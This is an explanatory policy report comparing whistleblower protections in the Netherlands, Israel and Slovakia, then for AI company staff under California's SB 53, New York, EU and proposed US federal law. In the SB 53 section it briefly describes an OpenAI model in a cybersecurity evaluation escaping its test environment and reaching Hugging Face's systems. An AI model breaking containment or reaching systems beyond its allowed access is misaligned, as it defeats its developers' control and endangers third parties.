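The trade union federation FNV wanted the authority to have the power to fine employers that retaliate, and more staff to use that power. Employers' organizations objected that a company could be punished twice for the same act, since the worker can already sue. But compensation and fines serve different purposes, which weakens the objection. Free legal help makes a lawsuit affordable but does not replace fines, because an employer that expects the worker to give up still risks little by retaliating. The authority still could not impose fines when it published its annual report in March 2026, in which it called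 this power a necessary final part of the protection.

### Free legal and psychological help

Since February 2024, whistleblowers have been able to get a free lawyer or mediator, whatever their income, if the authority refers them to the Legal Aid Board. The help covers legal disputes arising from their report, including those over retaliation. The authority referred 38 people in 2025.

Psychological and social support has been available through the charity Victim Support Netherlands since September 2022. The authority had referred 35 people there by the end of 2025. That year it also began paying for a psychologist and stress coaching on a trial basis.

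The research firm Kwink evaluated both schemes in 2026. *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2026), the minister's letter of August 28, summarizes the results. Users valued the help, and Kwink concluded that the legal scheme put workers in a stronger position against their employers. Some users had wanted more intensive psychological treatment, and others had expected the lawyer to pursue the wrongdoing itself. Lawyers complained about their fees. Hardly anyone had chosen mediation, so Kwink could not measure its effect.

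Few whistleblowers knew about the schemes, and few of the unions and confidential advisers who help them did either. The results therefore describe a small group that had found the authority and obtained a referral. They do not show how many workers won their cases or kept their jobs, and those figures would be the best test of the minister's decision to delay fines.

Funding for the psychological support runs until September 2027 and for the legal help until February 2028. The minister promised parliament a long-term plan in the spring of 2027. A full evaluation of the 2023 law was due to start at the end of 2026.

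## Israel and Slovakia: offices that can block or undo a dismissal

The Dutch Authority can find that an employer retaliated, but it cannot keep the worker in the job. Israel's State Comptroller, who is also the ombudsman, can order a public employer to cancel a dismissal hearing or reinstate someone it has fired. In Slovakia, an employer needs the consent of the Whistleblower Protection Office to act against a worker with protected status, and the office can suspend an action the employer has already taken.

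Both offices have recently had trouble with politicians. Israel had no comptroller for almost five months in 2026, during which nobody could issue a protective order. Slovakia's parliament voted in December 2025 to abolish its office.

### Why Israel gave the power to its auditor

In January 1979 Amnon Rubinstein, a member of the Knesset (Israel's parliament), proposed a law to protect public servants who reported corruption. According to Cohen and Damti's *חושפים, חשופים* ("Exposing, Exposed", 2021), a committee under the lawyer Moshe Ben-Ze'ev concluded that these workers needed fast, cheap protection. It chose the State Comptroller to provide it because the comptroller already audited public bodies and knew how they worked, and it wanted the comptroller's orders to bind employers like a court judgment. The Knesset passed the law in May 1981. Workers had no other such protection until 1997,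 when a separate law let the labour courts hear their claims.

The comptroller is well protected from the government. Under the Knesset's *Basic Law* (1988), members of parliament elect the comptroller by secret ballot for a single term of seven years. Removing the comptroller for unfit conduct requires the votes of three-quarters of all members. The Knesset's Finance Committee sets the office's budget based on the comptroller's proposal, so no minister can cut it.

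### Who can get protection

The power covers employees of the bodies the comptroller audits, such as ministries, local authorities, state-owned companies and public corporations, so an engineer at a private manufacturer cannot use it. Contractors' staff are sometimes covered too. The Ombudsman issued a permanent order for a man whom a labour contractor had placed in a city's dog pound, and reasoned in another case that a researcher placed at a public corporation needed the same protection as its own employees. Company directors do not qualify, and elected officials rarely do.

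The 2008 text of the State Comptroller Law excludes police officers, prison officers and soldiers. In June 2023, a Knesset committee discussed a bill to include police and prison officers, according to the minutes, *פרוטוקול מס' 51 מישיבת הוועדה לענייני ביקורת המדינה* (2023). In a 2026 article in The Jerusalem Post, a lawyer who heads a whistleblower protection unit said that these officers were especially exposed without a comptroller because they could not go to the labour courts. The lawyer's comment suggests that they can now apply to the Ombudsman.

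To be eligible, a worker must have reported wrongdoing in good faith. Cohen and Damti, who work for the Ombudsman, explain that the worker must believe the report and have reasonable grounds for it, but need not be right. A civilian employee of the army received an order even though military police had not found enough evidence for his allegations. The report can be oral, and refusing to take part in wrongdoing can count as a report. The worker's motive does not affect eligibility, though it may reduce the remedy. One accountant had collected evidence of irregularities for ten years and passed it on only after the employer refused him a pay rise.

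The employer must also have acted against the worker, and fear of retaliation alone is not enough. The Ombudsman has counted suspension, lost overtime, a changed lock on an office door and removal from a staff WhatsApp group. A summons to a dismissal hearing also counts, so a worker can apply before losing the job.

The report must have made a "significant contribution" to the employer's decision, according to the Ombudsman's summary for civil servants. This sounds stricter than the American contributing-factor test. In practice the Ombudsman also shifts the burden of proof to an employer whose action seems unjustified. Timing is important evidence, but a long gap does not defeat a claim. One ministry tried to dismiss a woman 18 months after her report. The Ombudsman still protected her, because the ministry could not have dismissed her earlier, while she was pregnant and then on maternity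 leave.

### Whether danger to the public is enough

The 2008 text of the law protects only people who report "acts of corruption". The grounds are wider now, and the Ombudsman's summary lists them as corruption, severe harm to good governance and a serious violation of the law. Danger to public safety is not on the list, so a report of danger alone does not appear to qualify.

A fire inspector who reports that a city has skipped tests required by law can probably get protection, because the city has seriously broken the law. An engineer who warns that a new bridge design will fail, although it meets every current rule, has a much weaker case. The engineer could argue that ignoring the warning was bad governance, but would have to show how badly the managers had behaved as well as how dangerous the bridge was. Canada's law avoids this problem by counting danger to life, health or safety as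 a kind of wrongdoing.

### What the Ombudsman can order

The law lets the Ombudsman make "any order he deems right and just", including a temporary one, to protect the worker, taking into account the proper functioning of the employer. If the worker has been dismissed, the Ombudsman can cancel the dismissal or award special compensation. The Ombudsman can also move the worker to another post with the same employer.

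An order binds both the worker and the worker's superiors. Anyone who breaks it commits a disciplinary offence and may also face criminal liability. A worker who complains in bad faith also commits a disciplinary offence.

The Ombudsman considers a temporary order as soon as a complaint arrives. Staff then interview both sides and read the documents. The employer can answer the provisional findings before the Ombudsman decides. Filing a complaint is free and does not require a lawyer, but the Justice Ministry's legal aid department will represent complainants whatever their income. If the two sides settle, the Ombudsman can turn their agreement into a binding decision.

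Employers have few ways to challenge an order. The law bars courts from hearing applications for relief against the Ombudsman's decisions. The Attorney General can ask the Ombudsman to reconsider, as can the Civil Service Commissioner in cases about state employees and the head of the employing body in other cases. People have still petitioned the Supreme Court about these decisions. In one case, the head of a city's religious council, an elected official, withdrew his petition over the cancellation of his temporary order. A judge doubted whether he should have received the order in the first place.

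Workers also have to choose early between the Ombudsman and the courts. The Ombudsman cannot take a case that is already before a court, complaining to the Ombudsman does not extend the deadline for suing, and the Ombudsman's findings cannot be used as evidence in a later lawsuit.

The labour courts may also narrow the remedy. The Jerusalem Post's *Labor court judge weakens whistleblower protection law* reported that a Tel Aviv judge refused to have the civil service find another post for Eli Yerushalmi, whom the comptroller had recognized as a whistleblower, and reduced the compensation.

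### The deputy engineer in Ramat Gan

A case in the Ombudsman's annual report for 2017 shows how the office tests an employer's reasons. The deputy city engineer of Ramat Gan, near Tel Aviv, who worked mainly on building supervision, gave the police information that raised suspicions of crimes by city employees. The city then summoned her to a pre-dismissal hearing.

When she complained, the Ombudsman issued a temporary order that barred the city from holding the hearing or reducing her powers, status and rights. She kept her job during the inquiry.

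The city offered several defences:

- An outside consultant had advised it to abolish her post.
- Her work had been poor for a long time and sometimes amounted to disciplinary offences.
- It did not know, when it summoned her, that she had helped the police.
- The new city engineer had started the disciplinary process, and the deputy had told the police nothing about the engineer.

The investigators found that the consultant had recommended changing the post, not abolishing it. The consultant had finished work many months earlier, but the city began to rely on the advice only after the police investigation became public. The complaints about her performance were inconsistent with a letter of recommendation her previous manager had written only two months before.

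Many people at the city had suspected, while the investigation was still secret, that she was helping the police. Their suspicions were confirmed when the investigation became public, and the city summoned her two days later. She had informed on a head of department who was a friend of the city engineer, but not on the engineer.

She received a protective order. Each of the city's reasons might have sounded plausible in a dismissal letter, but the investigators could refute them only because they had the power to demand the underlying documents.

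### A nuclear worker's order

The Ombudsman has also protected a worker in a hazardous industry. In September 2011 an employee of Israel's Nuclear Research Center asked for help after telling the comptroller's auditors about corruption in his unit. He said a colleague had opened a letter the auditors sent him, and that others in the unit then humiliated and shunned him. His managers cancelled his leave and a training course abroad, and refused to let him take his wife to medical tests. The centre replied that it had not known about his contact with the auditors and that nobody had harassed him.

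The Ombudsman ruled that a public employer must also protect a whistleblower from colleagues, and issued a permanent order in 2014. Bob's *State ombudsman orders protection of atomic agency whistleblower* appears to describe the same order, and calls it the first in such a sensitive area. The worker had waited more than two years for it. Because the case concerned corruption, it does not show that he would have received the same protection for warning about a reactor fault.

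### Requests and orders

A freedom-of-information reply by the State Comptroller of Israel (2022) reproduces the office's yearly figures up to 2021. The last column below counts permanent orders, settlements and other cases in which the office reports that a worker got some relief. The 2021 count also includes three temporary orders.

| Year | Complaints received | Complaints closed | Temporary orders | Permanent orders | Closed with some relief |
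|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 63 | 65 | 19 | 6 | 22 |
| 2017 | 48 | 49 | 11 | 6 | 20 |
| 2018 | 44 | 58 | 5 | 5 | 22 |
| 2019 | 57 | 64 | 6 | 3 | 20 |
| 2020 | 53 | 52 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| 2021 | 41 | 46 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| **Total** | **306** | **334** | **47** | **22** | **101** |

About 30% of closed complaints in Israel ended with some benefit to the worker, compared with about 5% of reprisal complaints that lead to a remedy in Canada, though the Israeli figure includes cases in which the employer corrected the problem after the office stepped in. Settlements outnumber permanent orders, and employers have good reason to settle when they know the Ombudsman can issue binding orders against them. In 2018, 17 workers settled with the Ombudsman's help or agreed to let the Ombudsman decide, while five received permanent orders.

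Orders fell from 52 in 2016–2018 to 17 in 2019–2021, even though the office received about as many complaints (155 and 151). Matanyahu Englman succeeded Joseph Shapira as comptroller in mid-2019. Bob called protective orders one of Shapira's signature issues, so the change of comptroller may explain part of the drop. But temporary orders had already fallen sharply in 2017 and 2018, and the later complaints may have been weaker. Settlements also became rarer, so they do not seem to have replaced the orders.

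The Ombudsman issued 43 permanent orders between 2005 and the end of 2022. Twenty protected the worker's job or conditions, 12 awarded compensation and 11 provided for both. Most of the 11 offered compensation as a fallback, for example if the employer later dismissed the worker or the worker decided to leave.

The law sets no formula for compensation. Fifteen of the awards were fixed sums, from 5,000 to 700,000 shekels, with a median of 300,000 (about $100,000 at the 2026 exchange rate). Four others were for 36 months' pay, and one of these also included a pension.

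None of these figures shows how many of the protected workers were still in their jobs a year or two later. The Ombudsman commissioned the Myers-JDC-Brookdale Institute's study *The Effectiveness of the Protection Provided to Whistleblowers by the Ombudsman* (2024), which surveyed complainants and compared the office with the labour courts. Its abstract describes the questions and methods but not the results.

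### Five months without a comptroller

Englman's term ended in early July 2026. On June 3 the Knesset had narrowly chosen Michael Rabello, a lawyer nominated by the governing coalition, to succeed him over Yosef Elron, a retired Supreme Court judge. But several coalition members had filmed or shown their votes in a ballot that was supposed to be secret. On July 2 the Supreme Court annulled the final round and ordered the Knesset to repeat it as soon as possible.

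The speaker, Amir Ohana, did not set a date. The vacancy lasted until December 2, when a newly elected Knesset chose Elron by 106 votes to six, as Israel National News' *In Depth* (2026) reported. Rabello had withdrawn by then.

The office still had its investigators, but the law gives the comptroller personally the power to make orders. According to The Jerusalem Post, the office stopped its existing whistleblower inquiries and rejected new requests without examining them. One public employee, who said his employer had fired him for reporting wrongdoing, went to the labour court instead and spent nearly 90,000 shekels (about $30,000) on legal action.

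The Movement for Quality Government, a campaign group, asked a Knesset committee to appoint an acting comptroller. The committee had appointed one in 1978, when the comptroller was ill. This time it refused, saying the law allows a stand-in when the comptroller is temporarily unable to work but not when the post is empty. The movement then suggested that staff at least keep collecting documents and interviewing witnesses so that cases would be ready for the next comptroller. During the vacancy it was unclear whether halted cases would resume where they had stopped, or whether the lost months would count against the workers' deadlines.

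The rules on removal make it very hard to dismiss a comptroller, but they could not prevent any of this, because a politician who wants the office to stop working can also delay choosing the next comptroller. Letting the old comptroller stay until a successor takes over, or giving a deputy the power to issue temporary orders, would have kept the protection in place.

### Slovakia's two ways to stop retaliation

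Slovakia's Whistleblower Protection Office, known by its Slovak initials UOO, has operated since 2021. It can intervene before an employer acts or afterward.

The prior-consent rule covers workers who already have protected status. Suppose a railway wants to dismiss a protected signal engineer for stealing tools. The railway must first ask the office for consent, and the engineer stays in the job unless the office agrees. The engineer does not have to file anything.

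Suspension applies after the employer has acted. If the railway transfers a signal engineer to a distant depot a week after a safety report, the engineer can ask the office to suspend the transfer. But the engineer has to know that the office exists and ask for help while already suffering the consequences.

The Israeli Ombudsman's temporary orders are closer to a Slovak suspension, because the worker has to apply for them. The Ombudsman can still issue them before a dismissal, since Israeli public employers hold a hearing first.

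| Power | Who has to ask | What happens if the office does not respond |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli temporary order | The worker | The employer's action goes ahead |
| Slovak suspension | The worker | The employer's action stands |
| Slovak prior consent | The employer | The employer has to wait, unless the law treats silence as consent |

Israeli workers lost their protection while the post was vacant because nobody could sign an order. Under Slovakia's requirement of prior consent, a vacancy could instead leave employers unable to dismiss anyone with protected status, even for theft, so the government would have a strong reason to fill the post quickly.

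### The attempt to replace the Slovak office

The office's power over dismissals brought it into conflict with the government. The Interior Ministry suspended police officers with protected status without obtaining the office's consent, and the office objected. The government argued that protected status was open to abuse.

The police are a difficult case for prior consent. A minister responsible for the force may have good reason to take an officer off duty at once. But police officers also investigate politicians and their allies, and a minister who could suspend them without consent could stop an inquiry.

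On December 9, 2025, parliament passed a law to abolish the office from January 1, 2026, and replace it with a new Office for the Protection of Victims of Crime and Whistleblowers. International IDEA's *Slovakia* (2025) reports that the new office would have been under direct government control and that the law would have significantly reduced whistleblowers' protections. The law set off protests across the country.

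President Peter Pellegrini vetoed the law, but parliament overrode the veto the next day. Sixty-three members of parliament then challenged the law in the Constitutional Court, according to Silenská (2025), in *Slovakia's Constitutional Court suspends law abolishing Whistleblower Protection Office*. Their main objections, according to STVR's *Constitutional Court Suspends Law Replacing Whistleblowers Protection Office*, were that parliament had rushed the law through, that it cut short the term of the office's head, and that it would have allowed the authorities to review at any time protection they had already granted. Slovakia's Public Ombudsman, Robert Dobrovodský, supported the challenge.

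Of these changes, the open-ended review would probably have hurt individual workers most. Protected status is valuable because the employer cannot revoke it. If the authorities could reopen it whenever they liked, a worker who had reported a minister's department would have to worry about losing it at every change of government.

Ending the head's term early does similar damage to the office's independence. The White House dismissed the US Special Counsel. Slovakia's parliament tried to remove the head of its office by replacing the institution itself. A fixed term gives little protection when a majority can abolish the post.

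On December 17, two weeks before the law was due to take effect, the Constitutional Court suspended it and accepted the whole petition for review, as TASR's *Constitutional Court Suspends Whistleblower Office Reform* reported. The prosecutor general, Maroš Žilinka, said the suspension would prevent possible irreparable consequences. If the law had taken effect and the court had struck it down a year later, employers might already have dismissed people the old office would have protected.

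In January 2026, the European Commission sent Slovakia a formal notice that the changes might not comply with the country's commitments, and asked for more information. The dispute threatened Slovakia's sixth payment from the EU's recovery fund. According to TASR's *UOO*, the office said it had warned that abolishing it could put the payment at risk, and it began its own talks with the Commission.

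In February 2026 the office was still operating unchanged. The suspension keeps the office and the existing protections in place until the court's final ruling, which may uphold the law or strike it down.

### Can poor performers use these powers to keep their jobs?

An employer may fear that an incompetent worker will file a complaint just before being dismissed and then be impossible to dismiss. The worker has much to gain from even a temporary order, and the employer must keep paying the worker's salary during the inquiry. At the Israeli nuclear centre, the inquiry took more than two years.

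The Israeli figures give little support to this fear. From 2010 to 2015 the Ombudsman decided 105 complaints on their merits and found 20 of them (19%) justified. Those 20 were 6% of the 338 complaints the office closed in those years. From 2017 to 2020 the office issued 16 permanent orders and rejected 41 complaints as unjustified. Another 12 complainants withdrew between 2018 and 2020 after seeing the investigators' findings.

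Temporary orders are a better measure of how often the office stops an employer, because they take effect before anyone has proved anything. The office issued 47 in 2016–2021, or about one for every seven complaints. By 2019 it was setting an end date for each order and renewing it only when needed, because an order affects the employer as well as the worker.

An employee's bad conduct can defeat a claim. In 1994 the Ombudsman refused to protect a local government employee because there had been many complaints about him long before his report. In 1996 the office rejected a claim by a youth worker at a closed institution who had accused a colleague of taking favours from a resident. The Ombudsman found that he was dismissed for spreading the accusation among the staff after the director had told him to stop. The second decision is open to question, since an employer could describe almost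 any persistent whistleblower as disruptive.

Employers also use claims of poor performance or a need to cut staff as pretexts. One local authority criticized an official over incidents several years old, but only after he had reported wrongdoing. Another employer said it had to reduce its staff and then dismissed only the whistleblower. An office that accepted every such claim would have failed to protect both of them, as well as the deputy engineer in Ramat Gan.

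The law largely keeps courts from reviewing the Ombudsman's orders, so there is no meaningful rate of successful appeals to add to this evidence. The comptroller's figures also omit how often employers asked for reconsideration and how many temporary orders protected workers whose complaints later failed. The second number would be the best test of the objection. If most temporary orders ended in a rejected complaint, employers would have good reason to object, even though the office usually reaches the right decision in the end.

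The comparison lacks figures for Slovakia on how often employers asked for consent, how often the office refused it, how many actions it suspended and how many of its decisions the courts overturned. A high refusal rate could mean that the office obstructs legitimate dismissals, or that employers often try to punish people with protected status. Court rulings on the refusals would help show which is true. Without them, the government's charge of abuse remains unproven. Even if the charge were true, a short deadline for the office's decision and a quick appeal would address the abuse without letting the authorities reopen every whistleblower's protection.

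## What staff of AI companies can use in 2026

When Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, left OpenAI in 2024, the company wanted him to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize it. He refused, risking nearly $2 million of equity he had already earned, and OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). William Saunders, who left the same year, told a Senate hearing that staff who did not sign lost all their equity and those who did could not tell anyone about the agreement, the San Francisco Public Press reported.

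In June 2024 Kokotajlo, Saunders and 11 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them, because those laws cover reports of illegal acts and many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism, and to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organization with relevant expertise. They also asked companies not to punish staff who went public after other routes had failed.

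California and the European Union have since opened official routes to regulators. Neither has created the independent organization.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature passed *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) in September, and it took effect in January 2026. The law applies to frontier developers, which it defines as companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

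The act's main protection covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". They may report that the developer has broken the act, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

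Suppose a security engineer in San Francisco warns that an unreleased model could break out of its test environment. Sayidali and colleagues describe such an escape, in which an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SB 53 protects the warning if the engineer works on containment and has reasonable cause to expect $1.5 billion of damage. An expected $50 million of damage with no serious injuries would be too small a danger to qualify.

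The engineer may still have another basis for a report. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and comply with it. If the company skipped a containment test that it promised in its framework, the engineer can report a breach of the act, however small the danger. Employees without risk duties can also report such breaches under California's general whistleblower law. Workers at these companies should therefore read the published framework before writing a report.

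SB 53 would have been less useful to a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, because concerns like hers do not obviously fit any of the three routes to catastrophe that the law covers. A few weeks before she was fired, she had objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her departure had nothing to do with her concerns.

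A covered employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The list leaves out journalists, outside evaluators and foreign regulators, so it would not have covered the public warning Kokotajlo wanted to give. The definition of a covered employee does not mention former employees.

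If the company retaliates, the employee can sue or file an administrative complaint. The burdens of proof are the same as those for airline workers under AIR21. SB 53 does not list reinstatement or back pay among its remedies, but it preserves any remedies other state laws provide. The court may award legal fees to an employee who wins.

The strongest part of the law is its interim relief. A court can issue a temporary order once the employee shows reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred, and it must consider whether the company's action would discourage other employees from speaking up. An appeal does not suspend the order. Because the order comes from a court, it avoids the doubts about whether the Labor Department's preliminary orders can be enforced. But the employee has to go to court, normally with a lawyer, whereas the Israeli Ombudsman could order the same relief free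 of charge.

SB 53 sets no deadline for the attorney general to acknowledge or investigate a safety report. The attorney general may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies. From 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymized, aggregated information about the reports every year. Until then, outsiders cannot tell how many people have used the law.

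### The dispute over SB 53's limits

Earlier drafts of the bill covered contractors, board members and corporate officers. The Public Press found that amendments made between September 2 and 5, 2025, removed these groups and narrowed the range of dangers staff could report. An expert panel convened by the governor had recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties. The bill's sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, later said he could not recall the details of the late changes.

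Margaux Ewen of the Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, called the narrower scope "concerning". Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, argued that workers would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause. That overstates the burden, since the law requires reasonable cause, not proof. But a reasonable engineer can be sure that a safeguard is faulty without knowing whether the damage would come to $100 million or $2 billion.

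The law lets covered employees report a danger before it has caused any harm. The Public Press therefore understates the law's protection when it reports that most of it begins only after someone has been hurt. Several of the law's "critical safety incidents" do require actual harm, but that list determines which employees are covered, not what they may report. The clause on lost equity keeps a fall in a company's share value from counting towards the $1 billion threshold. The newspaper misreads it as a limit on what a whistleblower can recover.

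Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the limits. Companies feared for their trade secrets and reputations, and Gandhi said that if too many people had these protections, far more might use them unfairly. The concern about secrets is reasonable, because a description of a dangerous capability may also help someone reproduce it. But SB 53 already addresses much of this concern by limiting who can receive a report. It exempts employees' reports from public-records requests and requires the attorney general to weigh trade secrets and security before passing them on. A contractor's report to the attorney general is no more likely to expose a secret than an employee's.

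Outside evaluators, researchers from independent organizations who test models before release, are probably the most important group that the amendments excluded. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, point out that a company can use a non-disclosure agreement to stop evaluators from taking an ignored warning to a regulator, or even to the company's own board. Evaluators have less to lose than employees if a release is delayed, and they may be the only outsiders who have seen the model.

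Ganz and Koch also cite a survey of employees at frontier developers by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, the non-profit that Koch founded. Every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. Ganz and Koch do not say how many people answered, and people worried about reporting may have been the most likely to take part. Still, the unanimous answer suggests that legal protection alone will not produce many reports. The attorney general's office had announced by then that it was hiring an AI expert.

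### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025. The state relies on its general whistleblower law to protect AI workers rather than writing a new protection for them. That law covers reports of "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The worker must reasonably believe the danger exists but does not have to show that it could kill 50 people. The security engineer who expects $50 million of damage would have a better case in New York if the escape threatened, for example, a hospital's computers, because purely financial damage might not count as a danger to health or safety.

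The general law, section 740 of New York's Labor Law, also covers former employees and individual contractors. A worker normally has to make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body, except in cases such as imminent danger. No agency has to investigate the retaliation, so the worker must sue.

The Illinois legislature had passed a frontier-model safety bill, SB 315, by the time Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared state laws with a federal draft released in June 2026. Workers there can also rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act, which since January 2025 has covered good-faith reports of a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety.

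The EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can report and answer the office's follow-up questions anonymously. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, set August 2, 2026, as the date from which the EU's Whistleblower Directive covers reports of breaches of the act. Until then, for about eight months, people who used the tool had no protection under the AI Act itself, although the directive might already have applied if their report also concerned product safety or another listed area.

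| | California's SB 53 | New York's general law | EU AI Act and directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Employees with risk duties | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | People with a work-related link, including contractors and former staff |
| What qualifies | Catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53 | Substantial and specific public danger, or a breach of law | A breach of the AI Act |
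| Who receives the report | Attorney general, federal authorities, certain people in the company | Supervisors and public bodies | Employer, national authorities, AI Office |
| Who handles retaliation | Courts or an administrative body | Courts | National courts and authorities |
| Interim relief | Court order on reasonable cause | Court injunction | Available under national law |

EU law protects the widest range of people, but it covers reports of illegal conduct, not of danger as such. This limit matters less in AI than in most industries because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A worker can often report a serious unaddressed danger as a breach of that duty. The AI Office cannot reinstate anyone, so a dismissed worker has to use national law.

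Ganz and Koch suggest that American staff might take their concerns to Europe if no American office has the expertise to understand them. But SB 53 does not protect reports to a foreign authority, so the San Francisco engineer who used the EU tool could lose the protection that California would have given a letter to its attorney general. The engineer could reduce this risk by sending the same report to the attorney general first.

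### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

No US federal law specifically protects private-sector workers who report dangers from AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to create one. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) says the bill would cover current and former employees and contractors. They could tell managers, regulators, law enforcement or members of Congress about violations of federal law, or about a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

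The bill would also stop companies from using arbitration clauses to keep such disputes out of court. A worker who won would get reinstatement, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation, including legal costs.

The bill protects reports about a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, a phrase that could undo much of this protection. Gitau and colleagues argue that it gives the employer a ready-made defence. If the security engineer warns about containment and the company holds a one-hour review, its lawyers can say that it responded. The engineer would then have to prove both that the danger existed and that the review was inadequate. The bill does not define an appropriate response, and the term has no settled meaning in federal whistleblower law. Federal civil servants do not have to meet this extra condition when they report a danger, and the analysis sensibly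 recommends deleting it.

The bill also doesn't cover evaluators who work for an outside organization and have no contract of their own with the developer. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act had a similar gap. More than 1,000 of the first 1,600 securities whistleblower cases under that law were dismissed, many because the worker's employer was a private subsidiary and not the listed company. Congress later extended the law to subsidiaries. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone a developer has given access to a non-public system under a written agreement.

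Double back pay could undercompensate engineers at AI companies, because much of their pay is in equity. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide for legislators, cites self-reported figures that put median total pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44–57% of it in equity. If a court counted only the cash, a year's back pay would be between about $240,000 and $312,000. Doubling that gives between $479,000 and $624,000, or roughly one year of the engineer's total pay. The law on unvested equity is unsettled, so the guide recommends naming equity explicitly in the remedy.

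It also recommends letting whistleblowers whose visas depend on their jobs stay in the country temporarily. An engineer who has to leave the United States after being dismissed may find it very hard to pursue a case there, even with strong evidence.

The two documents, both published in July 2026 with Ganz and Koch among their authors, disagree about public disclosure. The analysis of the bill proposes protecting workers who go public when other routes have failed or the danger is imminent and serious. The guide describes such protection as unprecedented in the United States and does not recommend it. The Right to Warn signatories had asked for something close to what the analysis proposes.

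In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the defence authorization bill, which Congress passes every year. Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August that the amendment was the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote.

### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of a much broader bill, the Great American AI Act, on June 4, 2026. They wanted comments before formally introducing it (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

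Section 113 of the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026) covers whistleblowers who are current or former employees or contractors of almost any business. They may report an "AI violation", defined as a breach of federal law related to developing, deploying or operating AI. The section addresses danger only through a cross-reference to the law for federal civil servants, which protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. An AI company could argue that the cross-referenced paragraphs were never meant for private workers. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* mentions only violations of federal AI law, which would help the company's argument. Adding a plain sentence about danger to the draft would settle the question.

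The draft borrows AIR21's procedure but would also let the security engineer take the case to federal court and ask for a jury if the Labor Department had not made a final decision after 180 days. The remedies would include reinstatement with full seniority, double back pay with interest, damages and legal costs. No contract could waive these rights.

Under the draft, an outside evaluator could bring a claim if their own employer fired them for reporting a violation. But the draft defines an employer as the business that pays the worker, so a developer could probably punish the evaluation organization by ending its access to models.

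The draft would also suspend for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. General whistleblower laws such as New York's would stay in force. The effect on SB 53 is harder to predict. Its ban on retaliation regulates employment, but its duties to publish and follow a safety framework concern model development much more directly. If those duties lapsed, employees would have fewer breaches to report, even if the ban on retaliation remained. Section 113 has no expiry date of its own, so the federal protection would outlast the suspension.

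Obernolte's next draft, dated July 22, contains no whistleblower protection. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would instead let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The largest developers would have to hire licensed outside organizations to assess their safety and give them access to records and personnel. Members of the public, presumably including employees, could report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department in confidence.

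Those powers would give a safety report more practical effect than it has under SB 53, because the official who read it could stop the model. But the bill would not protect an engineer fired for answering an assessor's questions honestly. The FRONTIER Act would also limit state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting by developers. Retaliation is not on that list, so SB 53's employment protections would probably remain.

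In September 2026 senators from both parties were negotiating another AI safety bill. The resignation of an Anthropic researcher was a major reason for the talks, according to LaCasse in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Negotiators wanted the bill to override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. If the final text overrode SB 53 without replacing its protection, Californian staff would lose their right to report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law.

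None of SB 53, the EU's AI Act or these House and Senate bills creates an ombudsman for AI safety reports, and no such office appears to exist elsewhere. The laws and bills rely on courts, labor officials and regulators. A worker who wants confidential advice before choosing among these has to get it from the company or a charity.

### Company channels

SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. The developer must give an employee who reports monthly updates on its investigation and its actions in response. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, excluding anyone the report accuses.

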